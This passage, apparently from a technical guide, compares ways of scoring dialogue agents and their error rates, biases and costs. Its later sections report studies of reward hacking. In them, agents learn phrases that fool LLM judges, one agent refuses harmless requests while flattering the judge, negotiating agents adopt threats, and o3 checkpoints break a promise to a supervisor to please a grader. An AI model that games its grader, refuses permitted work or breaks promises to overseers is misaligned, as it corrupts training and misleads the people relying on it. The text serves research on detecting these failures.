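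These results don't rule out finetuned judges for a fixed task, which many training projects have. If an agent will only bargain for second-hand goods under one set of rules, a good classifier for that task may be enough. Huang and colleagues also propose using the finetuned judge for cases where it is confident and GPT-4 for the rest. When JudgeLM passed half of its cases to GPT-4, the average result across four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 from using GPT-4 for everything.

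### Judging a newer agent

Even when the task is fixed, the conversations a judge scores may differ from those it was trained on, because the agent changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on competition maths problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested them on pairs from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell for all three judge models under all three training methods.

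Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the fall. Retraining provides clearer evidence. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better on those answers than judges trained on older ones, and they lost little accuracy on the older models' answers. For two of the three judges, further training the old judge on newer answers worked about as well, so a developer may not need to start again.

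Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. This suggests collecting labels in the scenarios the agent will train on.

These effects may differ in size in dialogue, because maths problems have definite answers, but the same mismatch can arise there. Yu and colleagues trained their scorer on GPT-4o's conversations and used it on a smaller agent. The agent had first learned to imitate GPT-4o, which probably kept its early messages similar to those the scorer was trained on. But by the end of training, its messages were about twice as long as those of the imitation-trained agent.

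### Training a judge to reason first

The judges tested by Huang and colleagues had learned by copying worked verdicts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, found that this method helped least with questions that take reasoning to judge, although their trend rests on only five categories. They trained their own judge by reinforcement learning instead. It writes out its reasoning, scores two responses from 1 to 10, and receives a reward with four parts:

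- 1 for the correct format, with penalties for errors
- 2 for ranking the responses as the label does, and −1.5 otherwise
- 1 for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the errors add up to no more than 2
- 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the label

If the labels are 8 and 5, a judge that gives 7 and 5 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.6, and one that gives 5 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so poor reasoning isn't penalized if the scores are right.

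GPT-4 produced all the training labels. On a test also labelled by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with 83.7% of the labels, slightly more than the 82.0% for a version trained by copying. On a test labelled by people, the difference was larger, 78.3% to 73.6%. Learning to reason therefore seems to have improved the judge's agreement with people more than its agreement with GPT-4. The judge also agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-4, which scored 66.5% on them in an earlier test, so a distilled judge doesn't always repeat all of its labeller's errors.

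The improvement didn't carry over well to other tests. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on four benchmarks. On three of them, Chen and colleagues' judge did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was finetuned from. The differences were at most 2.5 percentage points, but finetuning a model as a judge ought to make it better at judging. Larger finetuned judges didn't consistently beat general models either.

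Qian and colleagues' own judge is the best counterexample. They had several strong models discuss which of two responses was better, kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the correct verdict, and trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write such discussions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and useful changes of position. The judge scored highest on all four benchmarks, ahead of finetuned judges with 70 billion parameters. Some of its lead may come from its starting model, Qwen3-14B, which is newer than Qwen2.5.

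Xu and colleagues trained judges to run code while reasoning, which would let a judge calculate the discount on a bicycle instead of estimating it. A judge trained only on its own attempts did about as well as one first trained to imitate a stronger model, so the imitation step may be unnecessary. For questions of general helpfulness and safety, however, the training gave full reward only to verdicts reached without code. A judge that scores comfort or courtesy would probably gain little from running code.

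Adapting a judge to a new task may take only a few hundred labels. Qian and colleagues gave their judge 200 to 500 labelled examples related to each benchmark, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 3.5 points. A developer could collect that many human ratings of negotiations in a few days. However, the benchmarks mostly compare pairs of answers and don't show how well such a judge would score a long conversation.

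## Measuring a scorer's errors, biases and cost

A developer can test any of the four scorers by comparing its scores with labels on conversations that were not used to build it. The labels have to record what the reward should measure, which may not be satisfaction. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. The raters agreed well with one another, but 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying had failed the benchmark's own checks, nearly the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). For a booking, the final record is therefore a better reference than a rater's impression, provided that someone has checked the answer key.

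### Two error rates

Suppose people label 500 conversations and find that 300 succeeded and 200 failed. A scorer then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each one.

| | Scorer says success | Scorer says failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 real successes | 240 | 60 |
| 200 real failures | 10 | 190 |

The false-positive rate, a, is the share of failures that the scorer passes, here 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of successes that it rejects, here 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20. Researchers often report only the overall agreement, which is 86% here. That figure doesn't show that the scorer is four times as likely to reject a success as to pass a failure.

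The scorer reports a success rate of 250 ÷ 500 = 0.50, although the true rate is 0.60. If p is the true rate, real successes contribute (1 − b)p to the measured rate and failures contribute a(1 − p), so

measured success = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

With these numbers, 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. A developer who knows a and b can work backwards:

p = (measured success − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

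*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening. It also shows that the same scorer can err in both directions. With the rates above, the scorer overstates the success rate of any agent that truly succeeds less than 20% of the time and understates it for any agent that succeeds more often.

The scorer's errors shrink measured differences between agents by a quarter. Two agents with true success rates of 0.60 and 0.40 score 0.50 and 0.35, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 15. The better agent still scores higher as long as the error rates a and b are the same for both agents and add up to less than 1.

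The ranking can reverse if the scorer's error rates differ between agents. Suppose a third agent truly succeeds half the time but ends every conversation with a confident summary, which raises the scorer's false-positive rate to 0.25 and lowers its false-negative rate to 0.10. This agent's measured success rate is 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.575, which is higher than the 0.50 measured for the agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time.

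Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this when language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5. For the first judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with a single shared pair of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The most reliable method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

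### How many conversations to label

Only failed conversations provide information about a, and only successful ones about b. With n failed conversations, the 95% margin of error for a is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

The table shows how many labelled conversations of the relevant kind this formula requires.

| Rate to estimate | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
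| a, if it is about 0.05 | 73 failures | 203 failures | 457 failures |
| b, if it is about 0.20 | 246 successes | 683 successes | 1,537 successes |

The 500 conversations in the example estimate *a* to within 3 points and *b* to within 4.5. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, a random sample would need about 2,000 conversations to contain 200 failures. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten successes and ten failures, then using the results to decide which to collect more of.

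Even if the scorer rated unlimited further conversations, uncertainty in a and b would leave a margin of about 4.0 points on the corrected success rate. The 500 human labels alone would give the true rate to within 4.3 points, so the scorer adds almost nothing to an evaluation of the agent that produced those conversations. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a public collection of human votes between chatbots, and none gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A scorer is more useful for evaluating later agents without new labels, but only if its error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's results show that they may not.

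The labels contain errors too, so even a perfect scorer would appear wrong wherever a label was wrong. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a Claude Opus 5 judge matched the majority of five experts on 89.3% of ratings, while the experts agreed with one another on 77% to 88%. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority rating is more consistent than any one expert's.

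### What the errors do to training

In training, a successful conversation earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a failed one earns it with probability a. On average, a success therefore earns 1 − a − b more than a failure, which is 0.75 in the example, compared with 1 for an error-free scorer. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so training still pushes the agent in the right direction, but more weakly.

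Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much scoring errors weaken the training signal. In a large group, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by (1 − a − b) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the errors reduce this gap from 2.04 to 1.50, about a quarter. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, they reduce it from 3.33 to 1.68, about half, because most of the variation in its rewards now comes from false negatives.

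Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this formula and concluded that random errors change how fast an agent learns but not where it ends up, as long as 1 − a − b is above zero. At zero the agent learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments, a small model writing Python programs also switched from improving to getting worse when the value fell below zero.

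Real training runs are finite, and many include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that when this penalty is fixed, a weaker reward signal also lowers the agent's final performance. Correcting the reward for known error rates improved maths accuracy by up to 6.7 points.

Errors on single conversations probably do more harm than errors that affect a whole group. If all eight attempts at a task fail, a scorer with a = 0.05 still passes at least one of them about a third of the time. When it passes exactly one, that failed conversation gets an advantage of +2.65. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error on programming tasks. Without errors, the agent's best score averaged 0.900. Reversing every result in a randomly chosen 10% of groups gave 0.891, while reversing the results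 of 10% of individual attempts gave 0.864. They repeated some settings only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), adding 10% false negatives to the rewards lowered an agent's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while adding 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. One likely reason is that false positives are most common when the agent still fails most of the time. If the false-positive rate a were 0.10, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would get almost half of its rewards for failures.

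Most of this evidence comes from maths and code, and from errors that researchers added at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error a scorer makes matters more than how often it makes one. An agent can learn to trigger a false positive that depends on its wording, but not a random error.

### Correlation and inflation in graded scores

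For graded goals, the usual test is rank correlation, which is 1 when the scorer puts the conversations in the same order as people do. Suppose people score four negotiations 2, 4, 5 and 7, and a judge scores them 4, 6, 7 and 9. The rank correlation is 1, even though the judge's scores are all two points too high. With a pass mark of 6, people would pass one negotiation and the judge would pass three. Developers should therefore also report the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores.

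In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.92, but GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. A constant difference between judges leaves the ranking of agents unchanged, but a difference that depends on the agent can alter it. The gap between these two judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as Opus favoring its own family, though the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down.

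A correlation also depends on what the developer compares. The Opus judge's average scores for 25 agent versions correlated at 0.94 with their true success rates. But when two versions differed by less than 10 percentage points in success, the judge scored the worse one higher 31% of the time. On single conversations, it scored a success above a failure only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging over many conversations removes much of the random error, so a judge that is mediocre on single conversations can still rank agents well. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a judge of coherence agreed only moderately with people on single dialogues but ranked 84.3% of pairs of systems correctly.

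Training compares single conversations about the same task, so a developer who plans to use the scores as a reward should calculate the correlation within each task. This takes more labels than researchers often collect. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, tested judges on 50 human-labelled samples and kept the two criteria on which Claude Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. With 50 samples, a measured correlation of 0.5 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68. They then trained with a much smaller judge, partly because its scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's, but two correlations of that size don't guarantee that the small judge's scores correlate with people's at all.

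### Repeatability and separate figures

To measure repeatability, a developer scores the same conversations several times with the same settings and counts how many verdicts change. A parser or state check should give the same result every time. Bodhwani and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for repeated runs of their judge, where 1 means identical scores and lower values mean larger random differences between runs. A repeatable scorer can still be inaccurate, as when a search for "deal" makes the same mistake on every run.

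Error rates can differ greatly between kinds of conversation, so a developer should calculate a and b separately for short and long conversations, for each topic and for each agent. When Bodhwani and colleagues had a judge rate satisfaction alone, 24.1% of the retail conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 62.1% of the airline ones. But splitting the 200 failures in the earlier example equally among four topics would leave 50 for each and widen the margin for a from 3 points to 6, so small differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

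A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to score. For *ATOD* (2026), a test of booking-style dialogue systems, one author checked 2,880 of a judge's decisions and agreed with 94.0%. Agreement fell to 81.6% on whether an unrequested suggestion had been helpful. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa between a judge and human raters was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for dialogue quality. Models' quality scores correlated only weakly with how many tasks they completed (rank correlation 0.23).

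The test set should include obvious failures, such as empty replies. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

### Two methods on the same conversations

The most useful comparisons apply different scorers to the same conversations. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used 9,876 conversations from τ²-Bench to study failures in which the agent told the customer that the task was done. The benchmark's state check determined which conversations had succeeded. Advani measured how often each scorer rated such a failure as more suspicious than a real success. Five prompted judges, each with five different prompts, scored at most 64%, even when given the full task description. A small classifier trained on words and word pairs reached 85% on tasks it hadn't seen.

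A similar trained classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13% when each method could flag 10% of conversations for a person to check. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it would make a poor reward on its own. It also depended on the vocabulary of its training data. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached only about 69%. It needed 50 to 100 new labels of each kind to recover to 79–83%.

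Prompted judges did better when Bodhwani and colleagues gave them more evidence. A version that read only the messages and rated them as a shopper would scored successes above failures 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A version that was also given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the company's system reached 73%. This isn't directly comparable with Advani's 64%, because Advani included only the failures that sounded like successes and used older judges.

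String matching can beat a judge on a narrow question. Advani used lists of phrases to sort failed conversations into those where the agent claimed success and those where it admitted failure. On a sample of 200, the phrase lists agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time and GPT-5 83.5%. However, the sample excluded the 21% of failures that the phrase lists couldn't classify, where GPT-5 would have had the best chance of outperforming them.

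Rules and judges also tend to err in opposite directions. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), rules consistently underestimated how often web agents succeeded, while a GPT-4o judge usually overestimated it. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on two benchmarks where experts preferred GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result on maths answers, where a rule produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The value of 1 − a − b is therefore 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model.

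### What a training run costs

A run of 200 steps, with 64 scenarios per step and eight conversations per scenario, produces 102,400 episodes. A prompted judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 per episode would read about 205 million tokens and write about 31 million in total. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, and prices vary widely and change often, so the table uses three example prices.

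| Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.40 | $33 |
| $1 | $5 | $358 |
| $5 | $25 | $1,792 |

Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost of their judge at $0.60 per decision about one version of an agent. They ran 60 conversations per version in that experiment, so the judge probably cost about one cent per conversation, or roughly $1,000 for the whole run.

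The tokens the judge writes make up 13% of the total but 43% of the cost at the middle and highest prices. A language model that only extracts the agreed price might write ten tokens instead of 300, which would reduce the middle figure from $358 to $210. Scoring after every message is much more expensive because the judge rereads the conversation each time. With eight messages of equal length, it would read 4.5 times as many tokens and write eight times as many, for about $2,150 at the middle price.

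Using a small local judge means paying for the graphics processor it runs on. Gandhi and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter judge on one of their four processors because Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost too much. At an example price of $2 an hour, one extra processor for a 24-hour run costs $48. Training a judge adds little. The message scorer of Yu and colleagues took 20 processor-hours to train, or $40 at the same price, while their agent took about 192, or $384. At the highest prices in the table, a prompted judge could therefore cost several times as much as the rest of the training.

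Labels can cost more than the computing. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports paying annotators about $135, at roughly $15 an hour, to check a judge's verdicts on 300 conversations. Checking 500 would cost about $225 at that rate, but these annotators only had to agree or disagree with each verdict. If three people each spent five minutes scoring each negotiation from scratch, 500 negotiations would cost $1,875 at the same hourly wage. A developer needs some labels to test any scorer, and a finetuned judge needs a separate set for training.

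A parser costs almost nothing to run. Advani's classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per conversation on an ordinary processor, or about two minutes for the whole run, and a parser should take about as long. A judge took about four seconds per conversation, or 114 hours in total, though a developer can shorten the wait by sending many requests at once. A parser mainly requires people's time, to write it and to read its failures, as Albayaydh and Zhao did in their audit.

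### The four methods side by side

The costs in this table are for 102,400 conversations at the example prices above.

| Method | Typical error | Bias | Repeatability | Cost of scoring | Set-up work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching or state check | Rejects unexpected wording; passes negations and unchanged records | Favors agents that use the expected words or do nothing | Same result every time | Almost nothing | Write the rules and answer keys, then audit them |
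| Numerical extraction | Picks the wrong number or misses an agreement | Favors agents that keep to the format | Same result every time with a parser; may vary with a language model | Almost nothing with a parser; about $210 with a mid-priced model | Choose a format and a formula, then audit the parser |
| Prompted judge | Passes failures that sound like successes | Often lenient; may favor its own model family | 0.87 in the test by Bodhwani and colleagues | $33 to $1,792 | Write the prompt and label a few hundred conversations for testing |
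| Finetuned judge | Less accurate on new tasks and newer agents | Repeats biases in its labels | Nearly the same every time if it outputs a number directly | About $50, plus about $40 for training | Label separate sets for training and testing, and retrain as the agent changes |

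## What happens when an agent is trained against a judge

A developer usually measures a judge's error rates once, on conversations from an agent that hasn't yet trained against it. Training then favors whatever the judge scores highly, including conversations that it scores too highly. So a judge that passed a careful test can become unreliable within a few hundred training steps, even though the judge hasn't changed.

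Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 60% of its negotiations before and after training, and the judge always rejects 20% of the successes. At first the judge passes 5% of the failures and reports a success rate of 0.50, as in the earlier example. During training the agent picks up a way of ending failed negotiations that the judge often mistakes for a sale, and the false-positive rate climbs to 0.425. The same formula now gives

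measured success = 0.425 + (1 − 0.425 − 0.20) × 0.60 = 0.65

The measured success rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but the agent closes no more sales than before. Correcting the measured rate with the old error rates overstates success even more, giving (0.65 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. Failed negotiations now receive 26% of all rewards, up from 4%. On average, a success earns only 0.375 more reward than a failure, half the original difference, so the more often the agent fools the judge, the weaker the training signal for closing a sale.

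### Which errors training finds

An error affects training only if the agent's own conversations trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which error an agent will exploit first by multiplying two rates:

false rewards per step = conversations per step × how often the agent produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

In a run with 512 negotiations per step, a misleading closing phrase that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about three false rewards per step. A phrase that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of negotiations produces about one every two steps. Training will probably reinforce the first phrase sooner, although the second exposes a more serious flaw in the judge.

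Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. Agents exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer they exploited first had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Judges that grade ordinary answers well can still mark near-empty ones as correct. Agents exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 97.9%. The model it was finetuned from had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, but agents exploited it in only one of three runs.

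Whether agents exploited a judge also depended on problem difficulty, and none did on easy problems. Most honest attempts at hard problems fail, so a false positive is often the only attempt in its group that gets a reward. Its advantage is then about 2.6 times what it would be on an easy problem.

These agents almost never produced worthless answers on their own, so the researchers added examples of such answers to the agents' earlier training. Without those examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. This is less reassuring for dialogue, where the features that mislead judges are probably ordinary ones. A negotiating agent already writes long messages and friendly closings, so a judge that overrates them will give inflated rewards from the first step.

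A short trial run can also miss the problem, which may take hundreds of steps to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the agent learned to collect the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers.

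The agents also became less capable. On a test of health advice, ordinary training raised the agent's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark scored by another language model didn't always show this decline. One agent trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on it, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its score for following instructions had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how software environments respond, reports reward hacking of this kind that no one had deliberately introduced.

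### When people don't see the improvement

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) was the first clear case in goal-directed dialogue. It trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to imitate GPT-4's conversations, then trained it further on the agent's own conversations. Both stages used only conversations to which GPT-4 had given high goal scores. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the agent on the hard *SOTOPIA* tasks.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Judge–human gap |
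|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B agent | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 scored the small agent almost as high as itself, but human raters scored the agent nearly a full point below GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human scores also grew as training went on.

GPT-4's scores determined which conversations the agent was trained to copy. The agent never received them as rewards while it was talking, but selection alone is enough to cause the problem. If two conversations are equally good and GPT-4 overrates one of them, the agent is more likely to train on the overrated one and learn from whatever made GPT-4 overrate it. Imitating GPT-4's style may have added to the effect. The training did improve the agent, though by less than GPT-4's scores indicated. People rated it about two points higher than the untrained model on both believability and relationships.

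Reinforcement learning can produce a much worse result. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. They had dropped intention and style as criteria because even their best judge's scores on them correlated with people's scores at only 0.34 and 0.35. The model exploited the two criteria that had passed this comparison, similarity to the real reply and completeness of information.

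The reward, out of a maximum of 2, rose to about 1.4 for an agent that replied directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. The table shows two measures that don't depend on the judge. The first is the average log-probability the model gave to the real human reply, where a value closer to zero is better. The second is how often people preferred the model's reply to the real one, where 50% would mean no preference.

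| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, replying directly | −4.4 | Never |
| Judge's score, reasoning first | −10.2 | Never |
| Imitating real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning first, rewarded for making the real reply more probable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The agents trained on the judge's scores wrote long, repetitive and overly accommodating replies. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits, but new ones replaced them. Reasoning made the agent better at whatever the reward measured, which helped when the reward came from real human replies and hurt when it came from the judge. However, few goals come with a correct human reply to learn from. A developer could use records of good salespeople's replies for this, but the agent would learn to sound like them and not necessarily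 to sell more.

Finetuned judges have the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to write a counsellor's next reply, using rewards from a judge trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The judge's score kept rising over 200 steps, but the agent's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 in the last 50 steps. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Another agent, trained to write stories, put the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. Neither habit would look like an error in a single output, so a rater who sees one at a time could easily miss it.

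### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as correct. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly. Others were trained first to copy the reference judge's reasoning and then with rewards for matching its scores.

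The team trained three small agents against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The agents wrote single replies to general requests, a simpler task than negotiation. Both the training judge and the reference judge then scored the agents' replies to 1,000 new requests. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, measured before any agent trained against the judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores during training |
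|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 14B | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| Direct score with written criteria, 14B | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, without copying the reference judge | 86.0 | Eventually fell |

A judge's initial agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted how training against it would turn out. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the agents trained against it received higher and higher scores from the reference judge. For agents trained against direct judges, those scores eventually fell. Larger direct judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent it.

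The reasoning judges did better by the experiment's own measure, but the researchers found the same trick in all 100 replies they read by a Llama agent trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The agent refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay on good habits, and surrounded the refusal with text meant to win the judge's approval. The reference judge's instructions already warned against manipulation, and rewriting them several times to target this trick did not stop it.

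The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama agent's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The other two agents did less well there, so not every model learns the trick equally easily.

The last row of the table suggests why this happened. Agents trained against a reasoning judge that had not copied the reference judge's reasoning fooled only that judge. Copying the reasoning probably passed on the reference judge's blind spots, so a trick that worked on one judge also worked on the other.

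### Preferences learned from the simulated partner

A judge can also correctly score a conversation that would never have happened with a person. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied four systems that choose a strategy for each turn in price negotiation, emotional support and persuading someone to give to charity. One of the systems was PPDPP, the planner that trains on the average of ten answers from a judge.

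Training narrowed the agents' choices. With GPT-4.1 on the charity task, a simple prompt asking for the best strategy had a bias score of 1.02, while PPDPP scored 2.92 (higher means a stronger preference for certain strategies). The entropy of PPDPP's choices, which would be 0 if it always used the same strategy, was 0.26, compared with 2.08 for the simple prompt. The two systems that search for a good strategy during the conversation sometimes showed less bias than the simple prompt, mainly in emotional support.

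To find the source, the researchers tried three language models in every combination as the agent, the simulated partner and the judge. They compared the resulting mixes of strategies on a scale where 1 means identical. In price negotiation, changing the partner's model gave similarities of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing the agent's or the judge's model gave 0.6 to 0.8. Most of the preference therefore came from the partner. (The judge had more influence on the charity task, at 0.4, although the paper's own explanation assumes that it had less there, so that figure may be a slip.)

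Giving the simulated partners varied personalities didn't reduce the bias score. It rose in all 36 comparisons, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The score may have risen because a described personality makes a partner more predictable and therefore easier to exploit.

When Huang and colleagues added threats and other inappropriate tactics to the list of strategies, the agents used them more and more over ten rounds of training, often with rising success rates. In one example, a simulated seller who had offered a sofa set for $550 gives in to repeated threats and sells it for $420. A judge that records a sale at $420 is correct, but a real seller might well have walked away. A better judge wouldn't fix this mismatch, and neither would human raters who only checked the transcript for a deal.

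### Aiming at the grader

So far the agent has only repeated what happened to score well. An agent might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and finetuned them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

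| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style across 14 tasks, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or leaders as training went on. When the documents set users against leaders, training had little effect. This makes it unlikely that later versions simply learned the documents better, though the trend was weak on some of the tasks.

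The experiment involved coding, and the grader in the documents was mostly an automatic check on code, so it doesn't show that dialogue agents behave this way. If they did, they wouldn't need to discover a judge's errors by chance. An agent that already knew what judges tend to like would, in the terms of Lyu and colleagues, produce those patterns often from the start. It might also adapt quickly to a replacement judge, which would weaken some of the remedies.

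### Fresh labels and a judge kept out of training

The most dependable check is to have people label conversations from the trained agent, and a small sample is enough. In the example at the start of this section, 4% of the conversations that the judge passes are failures before training and 26% are afterwards. If people read 50 conversations that the judge has passed, they should find about two failures before training and 13 afterwards. Each check of 50 conversations costs about $190 with three raters at the wage and speed assumed earlier. Repeating it every 50 steps of a 200-step run would cost about $750.

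Small samples work less well for graded goals, as *SOTOPIA-RL* showed when people scored 28 conversations per agent. But in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, 100 comparisons were plenty because the trained agents never won.

Labels don't remove the problem, but they let a developer detect it and go back to the best saved version of the agent. In the counselling experiment, doing so would have recovered 0.30 points on MindEval.

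Using a second judge that takes no part in training is cheaper, but the results are mixed. The tricks that Gandhi and colleagues' agents learned against a much smaller judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and colleagues' reference judge also exposed the agents trained against direct judges, but it missed the refusals, as did GPT-4.1. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, five model judges from several companies measured a clear improvement that people barely noticed.

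A fall in the second judge's score is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, while a rise is only weak evidence of progress. The second judge is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the first. A model that supplied the first judge's training labels is a poor choice, and another model from the same company may be too (OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1).

### Retraining the judge and adding penalties

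Retraining a judge on labelled examples of the errors an agent has found doesn't always prevent further exploitation. Singh and colleagues found that retraining restored accuracy on newer maths answers, but those answers came from models that weren't training against the judge. Baldo and colleagues retrained their judge on the habits they had discovered and then trained an agent against it, and the agent still learned to exploit it. Training over several turns with a simulated patient didn't prevent this either.

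A repaired reward may also fail when training runs longer than the repair was tested for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected the rewards for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic control. Agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used.

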